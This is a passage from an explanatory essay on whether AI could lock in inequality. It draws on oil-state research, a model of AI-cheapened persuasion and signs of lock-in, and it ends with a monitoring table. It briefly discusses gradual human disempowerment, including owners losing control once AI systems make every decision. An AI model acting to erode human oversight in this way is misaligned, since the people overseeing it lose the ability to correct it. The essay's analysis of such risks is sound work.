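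Kulveit and colleagues also argue that these losses would reinforce one another. Today, people can use one kind of influence to make up for a lack of another. Workers with little bargaining power can elect a government that raises the minimum wage, and citizens with a bad government can support newspapers that expose it. People could no longer do this if they lost influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. Even a small group of humans might not benefit in the end, because owners who leave every decision to AI systems could lose control too.

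The argument describes a possible future, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The United States is still far from the point where its government could ignore workers. According to the Congressional Budget Office, personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, and corporate taxes about 11%. Most of the 84% came from pay, though some came from investment income.

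### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from a resource such as oil, which needs few workers, instead of from taxing their people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, hand out benefits and pay for large security forces, so citizens had less reason to demand a say and less chance of getting one.

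But countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, and some were autocracies before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the 19th century. Countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent on resources, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic.

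Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of it, and oil wealth seemed to hold back democracy only after that. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether rulers receive the money, which fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues better than a simple link between oil and autocracy would.

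Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil may therefore do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. For AI, this suggests that a democracy will be in a better position if it settles how to tax and share AI income while its government still needs workers.

The comparison with oil states is imperfect. Their rulers still depend on people to serve as soldiers and officials, and full automation would end that dependence. But governments usually control their oil fields, whereas AI income would go first to companies that might move abroad or bargain over their taxes. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous benefits, which shows that people can be comfortable without having much power.

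### Cheaper persuasion and the opposition

Controlling information could protect a group's advantage by making it harder for opponents to win majority support. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how rulers would shape opinion as AI makes persuasion cheaper. In the model, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies, needs majority support to enact it and can pay to change people's minds. Each additional person costs more to persuade than the last.

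If there is only one elite, and it doesn't know which policy it will want next year, it never moves public opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer to one. When the public is evenly split, the elite can cheaply create a majority for either policy. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster.

Two opposed elites who take turns in power have another option. The one in office may try to build a majority so large that its successor can't afford to overturn it. Suppose getting the right policy is worth 1, and moving a share x of the public costs:

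cost = 25x²

The successor will pay up to 1, enough to move 20% of the public, so a 70% majority is safe. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the successor can move 40%, and a majority must reach 90% to be safe. If the cost falls below 16% of the original, even unanimous support isn't safe. In Kunievsky's model, therefore, when both sides have access to cheaper persuasion, it becomes harder to lock in an opinion.

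That reassuring result assumes that both elites face the same costs and automatically take turns in power. A real ruler would try to change both conditions. If persuasion became four times cheaper only for the elite in office, that elite could turn an even split into a 70% majority at a cost of 0.25 instead of 1, and the majority would still be safe from the rival elite. A ruler who could also use persuasion to stay in office would have even more to gain from it. Equal access to persuasive AI may therefore matter more than its price.

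The model also assumes that opinions stay where an elite has moved them. In the experiments on chatbot persuasion, only about a third of the effect remained after a month, so to hold a majority, a ruler would have to keep persuading people. Keeping decisions secret may take less effort, since an opposition can't campaign against a decision it doesn't know about.

### What could prevent lock-in?

Powerful people have a lot to lose if one of their rivals pulls ahead. 80,000 Hours counts this as a reason for hope, and in the midterms AI money went to both sides of the fight over regulation. But rivals can share interests that the public doesn't, such as low taxes on capital. Competition also gives each of them a reason to automate faster, which is part of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. Rivalry therefore protects better against a single ruler than against a small ruling class.

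A stronger objection is that others can copy models quickly. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case in which one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. If a country began with a quarter of world output and grew 10% a year relative to everyone else, it would have 99% after about 60 years. It would have to stop others from copying its methods throughout, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. However, if the pace of AI progress doubles, a four-month lag represents twice as much progress. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) adds that open models may not spread power if people need a lot of capital to profit from them.

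AI assets also lose value quickly. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, they are worth about 17% of their original price after five years, so a leader has to keep buying new ones to stay ahead. This makes it hard for a company to rely on an early lead, but it does less to limit the wealth of the company's owners, who can sell their shares and buy whatever comes next. Land, power connections and government contracts also last much longer than chips.

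Voters can still change the outcome as long as they keep their rights and governments obey the results. In November 2026 they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. This is good evidence that ordinary people can restrict something AI companies need, though companies may respond by building elsewhere. 80,000 Hours replies that elections every few years might have little influence if AI changes the economy within months.

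AI might also help citizens organise. It could summarise a 1,000-page bill, find other people with the same complaint or combine thousands of opinions into a proposal. Vincent and colleagues suggest that journalists, researchers and artists should bargain as a group over the use of their work in AI. They argue that anyone can copy information almost for free, so the people who produce it earn little, while those with enough capital to exploit it earn a lot. Without a counterweight, they think this could end in a "capital singularity", where a few actors, or even one, hold the wealth and information.

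Such bargaining might require changes to antitrust rules, which can stop independent sellers from setting terms together. Organising helps people use their bargaining power, but they have that power only while AI companies need new human-made information, much as a strike works only while a factory needs its workers. Governments and companies could also use AI to monitor and disrupt the organisers.

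### How to recognise lock-in

A high Gini coefficient doesn't show whether inequality is locked in, because it measures the size of the gap and not whether anyone can close it. The table instead lists signs of whether people with power can be challenged.

| What to watch | Ordinary inequality | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| The richest families and largest companies | New ones replace some of the old, especially after a new technology | The same ones stay on top through crashes and new technologies |
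| Government revenue | Most comes from many workers and consumers | Most comes from a few AI companies or their owners |
| Court rulings and elections | The powerful sometimes lose, and then comply | The powerful ignore or reverse their defeats |
| Strikes and boycotts | They cost the target money | They make no difference |
| Choice of AI supplier | Large customers and governments can switch | No workable alternative exists |
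| Knowledge of the best AI systems | Independent experts can test them and publish the results | Only the owners know what the systems can do |

Any one of these signs could appear without lock-in. A company can lead its market for decades because it makes the best product, and a strike can fail because it was badly timed. Lock-in would be a much better explanation if most of the signs appeared together and persisted after serious attempts to reverse them.

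Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring how far AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. This could warn people earlier than the signs in the table that appear only when a challenge fails, such as strikes making no difference and governments ignoring court rulings. By then, people have already lost two of the main ways to reverse the situation. Changes in government revenue and access to the best models could show up while voters and courts can still respond.
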